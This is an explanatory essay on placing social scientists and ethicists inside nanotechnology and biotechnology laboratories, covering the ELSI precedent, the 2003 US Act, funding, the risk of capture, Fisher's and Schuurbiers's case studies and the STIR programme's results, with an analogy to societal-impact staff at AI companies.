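# Social scientists in nanotechnology laboratories and what their record implies for frontier AI companies

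## Why social scientists were placed in nanotechnology laboratories

Nanotechnology is the science and engineering of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials of that size can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. This makes them useful in electronics, medicine and manufacturing, but it also means safety tests on the bulk substance may not apply to them. Congress appropriated $20.9 billion for the field between 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

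From about 2003, laws and funding rules called for nanotechnology laboratories to include social scientists and ethicists, in the hope that they could influence research while it was under way, before there were products to regulate. An embedded researcher is a social scientist, ethicist or other scholar who works inside a technical group for weeks or years and takes part in its daily life. The idea was tried mainly in nanotechnology, although some of the best-documented cases come from biotechnology and synthetic biology laboratories that used the same methods. Companies that build advanced AI now employ people to do similar work, so the earlier record is of practical interest.

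### The precedent in genetics

The planners of nanotechnology policy had a recent model. In 1988 the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence all human DNA, gained a programme for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), which reputedly received 3 to 5% of the project's budget. The programme awarded grants to scholars, who studied the consequences of genetics while the sequencing went ahead separately. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) describes this as parallel research, in contrast to later attempts to use such work to influence technical practice.

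Critics complained that ELSI lacked independence, because a programme funded from the genome project's budget could hardly ask whether the project should exist. They also complained that its findings had no way of influencing laboratory work; *Legislating the Laboratory?* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) notes that critics faulted it for a "lack of integrative outcomes". Moving scholars into laboratories may give them more influence, but it also ties them more closely to the people they are supposed to question. Nanotechnology policy responded to the complaint about influence but did little about independence.

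Viseu, who spent three years as the in-house social scientist of a nanofabrication facility at Cornell University, came to regret that choice. In *Caring for nanotechnology?* (2015), she drew on that experience to argue for a return to something like ELSI's structure, with its own administration and grants. She wrote that ELSI, for all its handicaps, had funded important critical scholarship, and she was not sure that nanotechnology's programme had done the same.

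Government planners viewed ELSI more favourably. The historian Cyrus Mody reports that they credited it with heading off public fears, for example that the genome project was a cover for eugenics. He gives this as part of the reason why a social research programme was envisaged for nanotechnology from the start (Mody 2008, *The larger world of nano*).

### What the architects hoped for

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal spending on the field, grew out of informal meetings between agencies in 1996. The Clinton administration created it in 2000. That year, the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, held a conference on nanotechnology's implications for society. In the resulting report, *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001), Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two of the initiative's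 architects, argued for including social scientists.

Viseu quotes their argument at length. Social scientists and philosophers are scholars themselves, so they can respect the professional integrity of nanoscientists while offering a fresh perspective. With proper support, they could learn enough about a particular nanotechnology to evaluate it well. They are also "professionally trained representatives of the public interest" and can carry messages between researchers, officials and the public. Finally, their advice might increase the benefits to society while "reducing the possibility of debilitating public controversies".

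These jobs can conflict. A scholar may conclude on good grounds that a project is a bad idea, and publishing that conclusion may start the controversy the scholar was hired to prevent. Viseu reads the passage as an instruction to observe and communicate without disturbing anything. That reading is severe, since the text does ask for real evaluation, but Roco and Bainbridge did not say what should happen when the evaluation is unfavourable.

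The fear of controversy had several causes. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about nanotechnology in *Wired*, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published his novel *Prey*. Some critics suggested that nanoparticles might be the "next asbestos". The campaigning organisation ETC Group called for a worldwide moratorium on research and products, and many scientists expected a repeat of the European backlash against genetically modified crops. According to Mody, Congress later mandated societal research largely to help nanoscientists answer Joy and Crichton.

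The same concern came up throughout a House Committee on Science hearing on 9 April 2003, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* reported that witnesses argued the technology would succeed only if someone addressed the public's concerns. According to Semiconductor Digest, a nanotechnology researcher who testified found the "public relations nightmare" that science fiction could cause as frightening as others found nanorobots. The political scientist Langdon Winner was more sceptical and wondered whether much of the money would be wasted. He also proposed that panels of ordinary citizens assess the technology, which NetFuture, the newsletter he wrote for, called a crucial part of his testimony. Congress adopted both the panels and the spending.

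The planners seem to have misjudged the public. Mody cites a survey in which people who knew *Prey* viewed nanotechnology more favourably than others did. He also cites research that attributes opposition to genetically modified crops mainly to distrust of companies and regulators, and less to toxicity than scientists supposed. In a 2007 survey of 1,015 US adults and 363 leading nanoscientists, 38% of the public feared that nanotechnology would cost American jobs, against 6% of the scientists. The scientists were more worried than the public about new health problems, by 30% to 20%. Results like these make a better case for social scientists than the fear of a backlash does, because they concern something the laboratories did not know and could not easily find out themselves.

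### The 2003 Act

The policy became U.S. law on 3 December 2003 through the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153). The Act lists eleven activities for the national programme. Phelps and Fisher class seven as technical and three as promoting economic competitiveness, which leaves one for societal concerns.

That single activity has four parts:

- a research programme to identify ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns;
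- a requirement that the new interdisciplinary nanotechnology centres include work on such concerns;
- the integration of societal research with nanotechnology research and development, "insofar as possible";
- public discussion, through citizens' panels and similar events.

Among the concerns that Congress named was the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

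Phelps and Fisher distinguish "wide" integration, which means studying societal concerns and sharing the findings, from "deep" integration, which means using those findings in the laboratory's own work. Deep integration was new. Governments had usually relied on markets and regulators to correct a technology's social effects from outside, but now scientists were expected to consider those effects while making decisions in the laboratory, a practice scholars call socio-technical integration.

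The words "insofar as possible" left a lot open, and Viseu points out that Congress did not specify how to identify, manage or pay for the integrated research. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies but set aside none of it for societal work. It required an outside review every three years to consider, among other things, whether the programme had paid adequate attention to societal concerns. This review covered the national programme, not individual laboratories. The Act also gave social scientists no authority over research choices, meaning decisions about what to study, how to study it, and whether to continue, publish or release.

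The National Science Foundation spread the policy through its grants. *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, by Roco, Harthorn and colleagues, states that all 28 of the foundation's nanotechnology centres and networks had a component on societal implications by 2010. But Mody found that some centres had not engaged constructively with social scientists at all. Directors told him that people with their training found it hard to oversee and evaluate social science, and others reportedly worried that the work would alert the public to risks instead of informing it about benefits. European governments and the European Commission adopted comparable policies over the same period, so the cases come from both sides of the Atlantic.

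### The money

The National Nanotechnology Initiative reported spending $182.2 million on education and societal dimensions from 2006 to 2010. David Guston, who directed the nanotechnology-and-society centre at Arizona State University, calculated that this was 2.3% of the initiative's budget. Most of that money went to education. Viseu reports Guston's estimate that research and related work on societal dimensions received only 0.5 to 1% of the budget, or very roughly $40 million to $80 million over the five years.

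Some published figures are higher because agencies defined the category differently. The National Science Foundation classed 16% of its 2007 nanotechnology budget request as "societal dimensions", but this included education as well as research on environmental, health and safety risks. The target of about 4% that Mody gives for the whole initiative also covers education and outreach.

If the funding Guston estimated had been split evenly among the 28 centres and networks, each would have received about $300,000 to $600,000 a year, enough for a few salaries. But the split was uneven, and two specialist centres, in Arizona and at Santa Barbara, together received over $23 million from 2005 to 2015, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). A technical facility was therefore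 likely to have one or two social scientists, if any, among a much larger technical staff.

### Three arrangements

The Act did not specify how social scientists should work with laboratories, and at least three arrangements emerged. They differ mainly in who pays the social scientist and who can end the arrangement.

A visiting embedded researcher joins a laboratory for a limited period, funded by an outside body such as a university or research council. The laboratory controls the researcher's access but not their salary. The visitor is often a doctoral student, who leaves with material for a thesis whether or not the scientists have changed anything.

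A salaried in-house social scientist has a desk and a job title, attends staff meetings, and can follow the work for years. The host also pays the salary, defines the job, judges the social scientist's performance and decides whether to renew the contract.

A separate centre has its own grant, director and staff of social scientists, and works with laboratories from outside. It can choose its questions and support colleagues who disagree with the laboratory scientists, but laboratories may ignore it. A centre can also place researchers inside laboratories, as the Arizona centre did when it sent visiting researchers to laboratories elsewhere.

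AI companies mostly use the salaried form. Their societal-impact staff study how the company's systems affect people and institutions, such as how customers use a model or how it affects jobs, elections or the treatment of minorities. Their safety staff try to prevent the systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that act against human intentions. They test models for dangerous abilities, develop training and monitoring methods, and advise on whether a model is fit for release. Many safety staff are machine-learning researchers who help build the product, so they have more in common with their colleagues than a sociologist has with a group of chemists. In this respect, the comparison with nanotechnology fits societal-impact staff better.

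### What counts as a change

Reports on embedding tend to describe success in general terms such as awareness, dialogue or capacity. To compare one case with another it helps to ask what the technical people did differently, on a scale of five steps:

1. **Changed talk.** Scientists use the language of ethics or responsibility in conversation, grant applications or publicity.
2. **Changed reflection.** They notice a consideration or an alternative that they had overlooked, but carry on as before.
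3. **Changed procedure.** The goal stays the same and the way of working alters, for example in the handling of waste or the review of experiments.
4. **Changed research direction.** The group takes up a different question, material or application.
5. **A project stopped or delayed.** The group drops, postpones or withholds something that it would otherwise have pursued, published or released.

Scholars disagree about how far up the scale embedding should reach. Fisher and colleagues say successful integration "demonstrably changes technical practice", which suggests the third step or higher. Guston, whose definition they quote, aims at "long-term reflective capacity building", and by that standard the second step is already an achievement. A higher step is not necessarily better, since cancelling a harmless and useful project benefits nobody.

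The evidence tends to be firmer for changes such as a new procedure or an abandoned project, which leave traces that an outsider can check. Evidence of changes in talk and reflection often rests on the notes of the embedded researcher, who has a stake in the result. Viseu also reports that scholars who judged their own embedding a failure mostly did not publish, and instead described it at conferences, with some shame. The published record therefore probably makes the method look more successful than it was.

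### Capture

Embedded researchers can fail because nobody listens to them. They can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the organisation they were meant to question. Agreeing with the organisation does not prove capture, since a social scientist may examine a project honestly and find nothing wrong. Disagreements are better evidence, as is whether the researcher could publish an objection, raise it with someone who had the power to act on it, and still keep the job.

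The most visible cause of capture is dependence. Whoever controls a researcher's salary, access or references can discourage criticism without forbidding it. Viseu argues that an inside position offers more influence in theory but leaves the researcher "more vulnerable to pressure". Her remedies include teams instead of lone individuals, funding the host does not control, and evaluation by other social scientists.

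Capture can also happen when the researcher comes to see problems the way the host does. The evidence for this is less clear. Edward Hackett and Diana Rhoten, whom Viseu cites, concluded that after some years inside an organisation an embedded researcher will try to avoid "any possibility" of harming it. They attributed this to the strain of being half insider and half outsider, and denied that the researcher had "gone native". In both cases the researcher withholds criticism, so the host may not notice the difference.

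The remaining route is to give social scientists a harmless role, such as running a website, speaking to schools or compiling a list of ethical issues. They may still think independently and even speak freely, because their work doesn't affect research decisions. David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, complained in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ethical Evaluations of Nanotechnology* (2009) that ethical discussion was often left to the end of scientific conferences or "outsourced to social scientists". The programme's own leaders recognised the problem. In 2010, Roco and colleagues recommended that social scientists study nanotechnology's implications instead of serving outreach goals. In 2024, a National Nanotechnology Coordination Office workshop was still advising the initiative to "move beyond seeking public acceptance".

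## Colorado, Delft and Tempe: one embedded researcher in one laboratory

The simplest form of embedding places one outside scholar in one laboratory. Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, spent 33 months in the Thermal and Nanotechnology Laboratory at the University of Colorado at Boulder. His method became the model for Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a later programme of coordinated laboratory studies. The programme's annual report, Fisher and Guston's *STIR* (2012), gives the length of his stay. Roop Mahajan, the engineer who ran the laboratory, had encouraged him to come, was one of his academic advisers and co-wrote articles about the study. Fisher therefore began with more goodwill than most outsiders could expect, and the published account comes largely from two people with a stake in the method.

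Fisher first watched how the graduate students made decisions. He presented his early findings in April 2006 on a poster, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*. The students had a good deal of influence over technical matters because much of the work was trial and error and they were free to run it. They could easily name benefits their research might bring but had difficulty identifying possible harms. Despite their influence, they thought that societal concerns were the group leader's responsibility and were relevant only before research began.

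### Adjusting research while it is under way

Fisher called his approach midstream modulation. *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), by Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, divides decisions about a technology into three groups. Upstream, governments and funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, users and regulators decide whether to accept the result.

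Funders usually have to decide before anyone knows what a technology will do, and regulators often act after the technology has become hard to change. Researchers work between these points, seeing results as they come in while they can still switch to another material or method. Fisher and colleagues concede that opportunities to change a technology's course may be few, because physics, budgets and the available expertise limit what a laboratory can do.

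The word "modulation" comes from Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology. He thought research had so much momentum that policymakers could do little more than adjust what was already going on. Flipse and colleagues likewise describe modulation as steering research rather than changing it radically. The method was therefore modest from the start and was not designed to stop projects.

Modulation takes three forms, and Fisher hoped each would lead to the next. In de facto modulation, social considerations influence research without anyone noticing. A student may choose a chemical because it is cheap or the supervisor prefers it, and regard the choice as purely technical. In reflexive modulation, the student notices such influences and realises they could have decided differently. In deliberate modulation, which the 2006 article calls "goal-directed", the student uses that awareness to change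 a decision for a purpose, such as producing less toxic waste.

Fisher and his co-authors acknowledged that greater awareness might not change what researchers do. They saw awareness as a precondition for change and made it their immediate objective. This corresponds to changed reflection, the second step of the five-step scale.

### One decision in four parts

Fisher used an interview form called the decision protocol, which breaks a decision into opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcomes. For 12 weeks in 2006 he took three graduate researchers through decisions they were making at the time. According to a summary of Fisher and Mahajan's *Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory* (2006), he tried to make the students aware that they could alter those decisions, but did not try to alter them himself. Researchers still use the form in much the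 same way. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes 12 weekly exercises in a study of five early-career scientists.

One of the Colorado decisions concerned carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders of carbon a few nanometres to tens of nanometres wide. They grow when a hot, carbon-bearing gas meets tiny particles of a metal catalyst. A student wanted to know whether nanotubes would grow inside a very thin fibre. The obvious source of metal was ferrocene, an iron compound that is messy to work with. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher 2008) sets out the decision under the four headings.

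| Part of the protocol | What it covers | The nanotube decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The problem or opening that calls for a choice | Can nanotubes grow inside a fibre? |
| Considerations | Anything that favours or limits a course of action | No known application, but a wish to try it and see; the fibre's properties and awkward size; the experimental procedure |
| Alternatives | The options the student can see | At first only ferrocene; later, perhaps ferrofluid |
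| Outcomes | What the student did and what came of it | The ferrocene experiment failed; ferrofluid began to give results |

Ferrofluid is a liquid full of tiny magnetic particles, and it can also supply the iron.

The protocol depends on repetition. If Fisher had gone through it once, he would have recorded only one option. A second emerged as he and the student kept returning to the decision, and the student remarked that it would remove the need for ferrocene. In *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (2013), Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues credit Fisher's questions with prompting the search for another compound. They report that the replacement increased the yield and made the process cleaner, with less fouling of the instruments.

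The example also illustrates the three forms of modulation. Curiosity and practical limits influenced the experiment before anyone discussed them, which is de facto modulation. The student's realisation that the catalyst was a choice was reflexive modulation, and the switch to ferrofluid was deliberate modulation, at least if cleanliness was part of the reason. But the student also had an ordinary scientific reason to switch, because the ferrocene experiment had failed. Many researchers would then have looked for another catalyst without a humanist's help. Fisher's questions may have given the student the idea or only made it come sooner, and it is impossible to tell which from a single case without a comparison.

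### What changed in Colorado

Fisher found no sign that the laboratory had discussed the wider aspects of its research, including risks, before the collaboration. The subject was missing from proposals, experimental design, papers and the assessment of doctoral students. When he raised it, he met some resistance, including objections that this was not the researchers' job and that other people would decide.

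Two of the three students went from resisting the discussions to supporting them. By Fisher's measure, all three became more aware of the choices and influences in their work. He quotes the remark that a project "could have been a whole different thing". These results belong on the second step of the scale.

Only one student changed what happened in the laboratory. This student introduced the new catalyst, disposed of materials differently, altered the experimental set-up and wrote safety rules. The last three are clearly changes of procedure, the third step. The new catalyst, ferrofluid, also fits the third step better than the fourth. It might count as a change of research direction, the fourth step, because the material was new, but the goal was still to grow nanotubes in a fibre.

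A doctoral dissertation from the laboratory, dated August 2007, documents the results of the switch to ferrofluid. It describes growing nanotubes on quartz with ferrofluid as the catalyst, including inside tubes and fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres. It also explores uses in heat detectors and coatings, although the student had not known at the outset whether growth in a fibre had any application. Fisher says that the discussions salvaged a research project. The dissertation is good evidence that the new catalyst mattered to the research, but much weaker evidence that Fisher's presence caused the switch.

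Looking back on his work with scientists in Colorado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory and at Arizona State University, Fisher acknowledged that talking about risks had temporarily dampened their outlook. He still judged the overall effect positive, because the discussions had also produced useful research ideas.

### Schuurbiers in Delft and Tempe

Daan Schuurbiers tried the method in biotechnology, as part of the STIR programme. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers 2011) describes his two studies, the first at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in autumn 2008 and the second at Arizona State University in Tempe in spring 2009. The Delft researchers used micro-organisms to make industrial chemicals from renewable resources and to build diagnostic systems. The Tempe researchers studied cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, as a possible source of energy. Schuurbiers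 was a visitor to the laboratories, and his public research funding came from outside them.

Eight doctoral students took part, two from each of four research groups. Schuurbiers followed one student in each group for 12 weeks and interviewed the other only before and after, as a control. He spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, or roughly 100 to 140 hours per study, shared between two students. He attended group meetings, went through the decision protocol regularly, and drew diagrams of each project, which the students corrected.

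The controls could have shown whether students' views changed without a visitor. But Schuurbiers does not say how the two groups differed at the end, and his evidence is mostly conversations with the four students he followed. A numerical comparison of so few people would have shown little.

Fisher had mainly tried to reveal the considerations already present in a decision. Schuurbiers also introduced ethical arguments when he saw an opening, and he held that researchers have a moral duty to reflect critically on their work. He did not bring a fixed list of issues. Ordinary questions about the day's work, such as why someone was wearing gloves or whether the cells would survive in a lake, often led to larger ones about safety, patents or the purpose of research.

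He sorted the results by two kinds of learning. First-order learning improves work within goals and values the researcher already accepts, such as by finding a faster procedure or complying better with a safety rule. Second-order learning questions the goals and values themselves, as when a researcher asks whether a line of research should exist or who ought to decide. The five-step scale is separate and concerns what people did afterwards. Researchers don't have to question their values to change a procedure, and questioning them may not lead to any change.

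### Help with the students' own work

Schuurbiers often asked whether there was a more efficient way to do something. When he saw a Tempe student repeatedly preparing small amounts of a solution, for example, he asked whether a bigger batch would save time. Students appreciated such questions but had often already considered the alternatives, though some questions were more useful.

While explaining past work to Schuurbiers and preparing a presentation for a work meeting, one Delft student rechecked the effects of removing certain genes and found a calculation error. The student credited both the conversations and the meeting. Explaining one's work to anybody can expose a mistake, and group meetings already serve that purpose. The discovery counts as changed reflection. Schuurbiers does not report whether the student then did the experiments differently, which would count as changed procedure.

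In Tempe, Schuurbiers suggested a new experiment to a student who was trying to identify a chemical that cells use to communicate. The student was testing candidate compounds one by one to see whether the cells reacted. Schuurbiers proposed instead taking a sample in which the cells were already communicating and checking whether the compound was there. Because the existing approach was not working, the student thought this "might be the way to go", but Schuurbiers does not say that anyone ran the experiment. This case also belongs on the second step, though it is impressive that a visiting ethicist could make a plausible technical suggestion after a few weeks.

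The same student saw from one of Schuurbiers's diagrams how many lines of research were running at once, and concluded that some would have to be dropped. If the student had then dropped one, that could have been a change of direction or even a stopped project, but the reported result is a new awareness of the need to plan.

The clearest change in practice concerned safety. Several researchers wore two layers of gloves to keep acrylamide, a toxic chemical, off their skin, but they opened cupboards without taking off the outer glove, so anyone who touched the handle later might pick up the chemical. Schuurbiers described this to the whole group at his last meeting. A heated argument followed, which extended to lab coats. Some members felt strongly that people should wear them, although hardly anyone did.

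A few days later, Schuurbiers heard that several members had started wearing their coats again. One explained that drops of a staining chemical had often landed on their clothes and skin while a clean, ironed coat hung on a chair. They had meant to wear it but expected colleagues to find it odd. After the talk, they saw a colleague in a coat and realised they would no longer be the only one wearing one.

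The episode shows what an outsider can do. The rule already existed and the researchers knew the reason for it, but wearing a coat had become slightly embarrassing. Schuurbiers got people to say openly what some of them already thought, and the first people to wear coats made it easier for others to follow. This is a change in procedure, the third step, and it is stronger evidence than most of the interviews because the behaviour could be observed. It is still first-order learning, since nobody had to question the research itself. Schuurbiers does not report whether people also became more careful with their gloves.

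### Human genes and research funding

The discussions of values had less visible results. One began when the Delft student who had found the calculation error needed to insert a gene into a micro-organism and could use either a human or a mouse version. The student discussed only technical matters with supervisors, such as how well the resulting protein would work and whether the genetic material was available. In an interview with Schuurbiers, the student gave another reason for preferring the mouse gene, which was unease about putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism". A synthetic copy of the human sequence would have troubled the student less.

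They went on to discuss public opinion, the assumptions behind genetic engineering and different theories of ethics. But the student had apparently already chosen the mouse gene, so the conversation brought out a moral reason for an existing choice rather than leading to a new choice. In Fisher's terms, de facto modulation became reflexive, which counts as changed reflection on the scale.

The same student had ordered a synthetic gene but did not see the work as synthetic biology, which the student took to mean building a whole cell from artificial parts. The student thought this might be 20 years away, so its ethics seemed irrelevant. Schuurbiers pointed out that 20 years earlier few people would have predicted that ordering a synthetic gene would become routine. The student then started to consider what else people might build, and suggested that extra regulation might be needed. Again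 the student's thinking changed, but there is no report of a change in the work.

The longest-running discussion was about the purpose of research. In their first interviews, all eight students said that research benefits society, but they were much less sure that their own projects did. Those whom Schuurbiers followed argued that nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful, so demands for social relevance hold science back. Yet most of the projects depended mainly on private funders who wanted practical applications. The students accepted this as unavoidable but still defended unrestricted academic research.

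Schuurbiers asked how a funder should choose between projects if their benefits are unpredictable. A Tempe student replied that politicians should decide, because they represent the public. Schuurbiers then asked what the student would do if many Europeans rejected genetic modification. The student talked about finding a different approach but was unsure.

Schuurbiers concluded that the students had come to see a contradiction between needing some standard of relevance to choose projects and claiming that relevance was impossible to judge in advance. The contradiction is less clear than he suggests, because a funder who cannot predict social benefits can still choose projects by scientific quality. It is also hard to tell whether the students had changed their minds or were giving way to a persistent questioner they had come to like.

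These discussions also belong on the second step. Schuurbiers did not claim that they had led to directly observable changes in practice, and thought their value lay mainly in the reflection. Two of his three main examples of second-order learning come from the same Delft student, who also proposed that every doctoral project could include an outsider who keeps asking why. One student in Fisher's study had new procedures, and one in Schuurbiers's was especially reflective, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the individual researcher.

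The students said that neither their ethics courses nor funders' ethical requirements had given them a comparable experience. The ethics interested them more than it had in a classroom because they had to choose between a human and a mouse gene that month. Embedding has this advantage even when it doesn't affect the choice.

### What lasted

A year and a half after the Tempe study, the laboratory's director said that some changes in practice had "stuck" and others had not. According to Fisher and Guston, the director thought that changes lasted only if they were related to the student's own research motivations. Fisher and Guston do not list the changes that lasted, so it is unclear whether the lab coats were among them.

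This is one person's impression, but it fits the Colorado case. The new catalyst was cleaner and also gave better results, so the student had good reason to keep using it. Researchers have no such reason to keep up a precaution that only takes extra time once the visitor is gone. Interest in the discussions seems to have lasted longer than some of the new habits. Three of the four Tempe participants contacted Schuurbiers several times after he left, with further observations and requests about the broader aspects of their research.

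Schuurbiers had similarly noticed during the visits that the students were reticent at first and became willing to reflect on values only once they found that his presence helped their own work. He concluded that first-order learning seems to be a prerequisite for second-order learning. He worked with only four students and did not try beginning with values and leaving out the practical help, so he could not establish that this order is always necessary. His conclusion is still plausible, because a doctoral student with experiments to finish has little reason to spend hours with someone who offers only criticism.

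If he is right, embedded researchers will do best where the ethical choice also serves the laboratory's interests, as when they help to find a cleaner catalyst that also works better. They will have more trouble with a concern that the laboratory can address only by working more slowly or choosing a less promising project.

### A guest without jurisdiction

The other main limit Schuurbiers described is that an embedded researcher has little room to disagree. The researcher is a guest who needs the hosts' acceptance, and Schuurbiers wrote that critical views "cannot be allowed to disrupt good relationships". In a serious disagreement about values, the guest has no "jurisdiction", a word Schuurbiers took from Anthony Stavrianakis, another researcher in the STIR programme. The guest may object, but nobody in the laboratory has to respond, and pressing the objection may end the visit.

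Neither Fisher nor Schuurbiers describes a dispute over whether a project should continue, so their studies did not test this limit. They also record no project that a group stopped or delayed because of their concerns. The projects may have been harmless. It may also be that a visitor who depends on a group's goodwill learns not to ask it to stop or delay a project, which would be a mild form of capture. Schuurbiers was aware of this danger and cited Brian Wynne, a British scholar of science and society, who warned that people in this role could become part of the structures they ought to challenge.

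Giving the social scientist more formal standing can help. Gorman and colleagues describe how Michael Gorman, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and Groves, a materials scientist, advised a master's student in materials science as equals. They started before the student had a topic. Groves suggested charting global problems and seeing which ones matched their technical abilities, and the group settled on work that might eventually contribute to understanding heart disease. The student tested materials for a tiny platform that could hold a blood cell still while researchers studied it. Groves later said that the social goal had kept him working on a difficult problem, which led to a patent application.

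In that case, a societal concern did help set the direction of research, the fourth step on the scale. But Gorman had a recognised role in supervising the student, and he arrived when there was no existing project to defend. Fisher and Schuurbiers joined projects that supervisors and funders had already shaped, which is one reason for the objection that people senior to the bench researchers make the important decisions.

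In his published reply to Schuurbiers, Wynne found the case studies valuable, but he also discussed a change of direction in research on transgenic organisms, which carry genes from other species. He attributed that change mainly to public controversy outside the laboratory from about 1996 to 2004, when protesters destroyed publicly funded field trials. Scholars of science and society had taken part in the debate, but he did not regard them as the main cause.

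## Thirty laboratories: the Socio-Technical Integration Research programme

Fisher and Guston organised the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) programme at Arizona State University to find out whether the method from Colorado would work elsewhere, and in weeks instead of years. The National Science Foundation provided $543,030 from April 2009 to March 2014, according to the grant record (Arizona Board of Regents, *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*).

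*Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a page of the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, describes a plan for ten doctoral students to carry out 20 studies, with each student joining one laboratory at home and one abroad. Other graduate students and postdoctoral researchers joined later, bringing the total to 30 studies in 13 countries. The grant works out to about $18,000 per study, although some investigators also had other funding. The studies covered nanotechnology and other fields, including genetics, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

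The investigators came from philosophy, political science, anthropology, management and other subjects. Ideally, they spent 12 weeks in a laboratory and regularly went through the decision protocol with its researchers, using the four-part interview form from Colorado. Fisher and Guston encouraged the investigators not to see themselves as more ethically enlightened than their hosts. The investigators could ask what else a researcher might do and whom the research might affect, but the researchers decided whether to change anything.

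Some investigators worked hard to be taken seriously by the researchers they studied. Christine Luk, who studied physics laboratories in the United States and China, took a graduate physics course taught by the director of her American laboratory. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, knew little genetics when she entered her first genetics laboratory. She became good enough at the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, to share techniques with researchers in her second laboratory. Fisher and Guston report that this skill earned her the researchers' trust and let her ask deeper questions. Schuurbiers had likewise found that students talked more openly with him once he was useful to them.

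Scientists often began the conversations by denying that their work involved decisions or politics. The director of Conley's first laboratory told her, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a researcher there finished an exercise with the form and said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Another scientist told Antonio Calleja-López, a philosophy student, that there were no politics in the laboratory, then looked at a diagram of his own project and began pointing to where the politics were. These are changes in talk and perhaps in reflection, the first two steps of the five-step scale. They are fairly easy to produce, since a scientist can agree that a choice is a decision without choosing differently.

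### The results in numbers

In his final report to the National Science Foundation, Fisher wrote that researchers in 93% of the studies came to see their work differently and to think in new ways about its societal context. In 83%, they deliberated more about values, and in 66%, they made practical adjustments to laboratory procedures and research directions. The 66% figure combines the third and fourth steps of the scale, and Fisher did not say how many studies reached each.

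Fisher also compared the studies by their use of the decision protocol, which investigators could adopt, alter or ignore. Eleven used it frequently to structure their conversations, eleven used it infrequently, and eight did not use it for that purpose. Readers can work out the number of studies behind the percentages he published for these groups.

| Use of the protocol | Studies | More deliberation on values | Practical adjustments |
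|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | Not given separately | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | Not given separately | 9 |
| Frequent and infrequent together | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| All studies | 30 | 25 | 20 |

These are the only whole numbers that fit his percentages, if he rounded down, and they add up to his overall results.

Ten of the 30 studies recorded no adjustment, including all eight studies without the protocol. If the protocol made no difference and those eight were a random draw from the 30, the chance that none of them would have an adjustment is about 8 in a million (10/30 × 9/29 × … × 3/23), so luck is a very poor explanation.

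All 11 frequent users of the form recorded adjustments, as did nine of the 11 infrequent users. Fisher thought the result for frequent users was the most striking, but if frequency made no difference, the two users who recorded none would still both be in the infrequent group about one time in four. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether using the form often is better.

The figure of 8 in a million is also based on treating the 30 studies as independent, which they were not. Ten investigators did two studies each, and someone who disliked the form in one laboratory may well have avoided it in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 people had done two studies each and that each person's two studies always had the same result. The equivalent probability would then be about 4 in a thousand, which is still small but roughly 500 times larger.

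### Why the split does not show cause

Even with luck ruled out, several explanations remain besides the protocol. Investigators chose whether to use it; Fisher did not assign it. Those who chose it may have been keener to change laboratory practice, and might have done so with any method. Those who preferred to observe and describe laboratory life, as ethnographers traditionally do, may not have looked for adjustments.

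The laboratories may also have influenced whether investigators used the protocol, which requires a scientist to regularly answer a visitor's questions about routine work. Fisher and Guston say that hosts were often reluctant at first, and one participant explained that scientists feared the visitors had come to enforce unhelpful notions of "ethics". If that suspicion persisted, an investigator might have had to drop the protocol, and the scientists would have been unlikely to change their work because of the visitor. Use of the protocol would then indicate a welcoming laboratory but would not itself have led scientists to change their work.

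Another difficulty is that the investigators reported their own results, and the form makes changes easier to notice. Filling it in every week produces a list of options, reasons and outcomes in which a change of course stands out, while an investigator with only general notes may miss it. The eight other studies reported no adjustments at all during the visits, which is hard to believe because researchers adjust their procedures all the time. More likely, the investigators did not record the adjustments or did not connect them with their conversations.

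Fisher's final report does not define an adjustment, and a recent study illustrates how much the definition matters. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, published in May 2026 with Fisher as a co-author, followed early-career scientists in Germany. One of them at first regarded public communication as a drain on laboratory time, but after 12 weeks said they would "absolutely join" the institute's open science day. The study lists this as a change in behaviour, although the scientist had only stated an intention. Another participant had already begun to redistribute project funds within the research group, which is much better evidence of changed behaviour.

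One of the study's five participants dropped out after five weeks for lack of time, and the analysis excludes that person's data. The exclusion is understandable, but it removes the participant most likely to think the exercises took too much time.

The results also come from laboratories that agreed to take part. In later trials of the method in the Danube region, the head of the research group or a manager decided whether to admit the embedded researcher, according to Interreg Danube, a European programme for regional cooperation. A director who expects trouble can refuse. Fisher could have avoided some of this uncertainty by assigning the protocol at random among willing laboratories and asking outsiders to judge the results without knowing which laboratories had used it.

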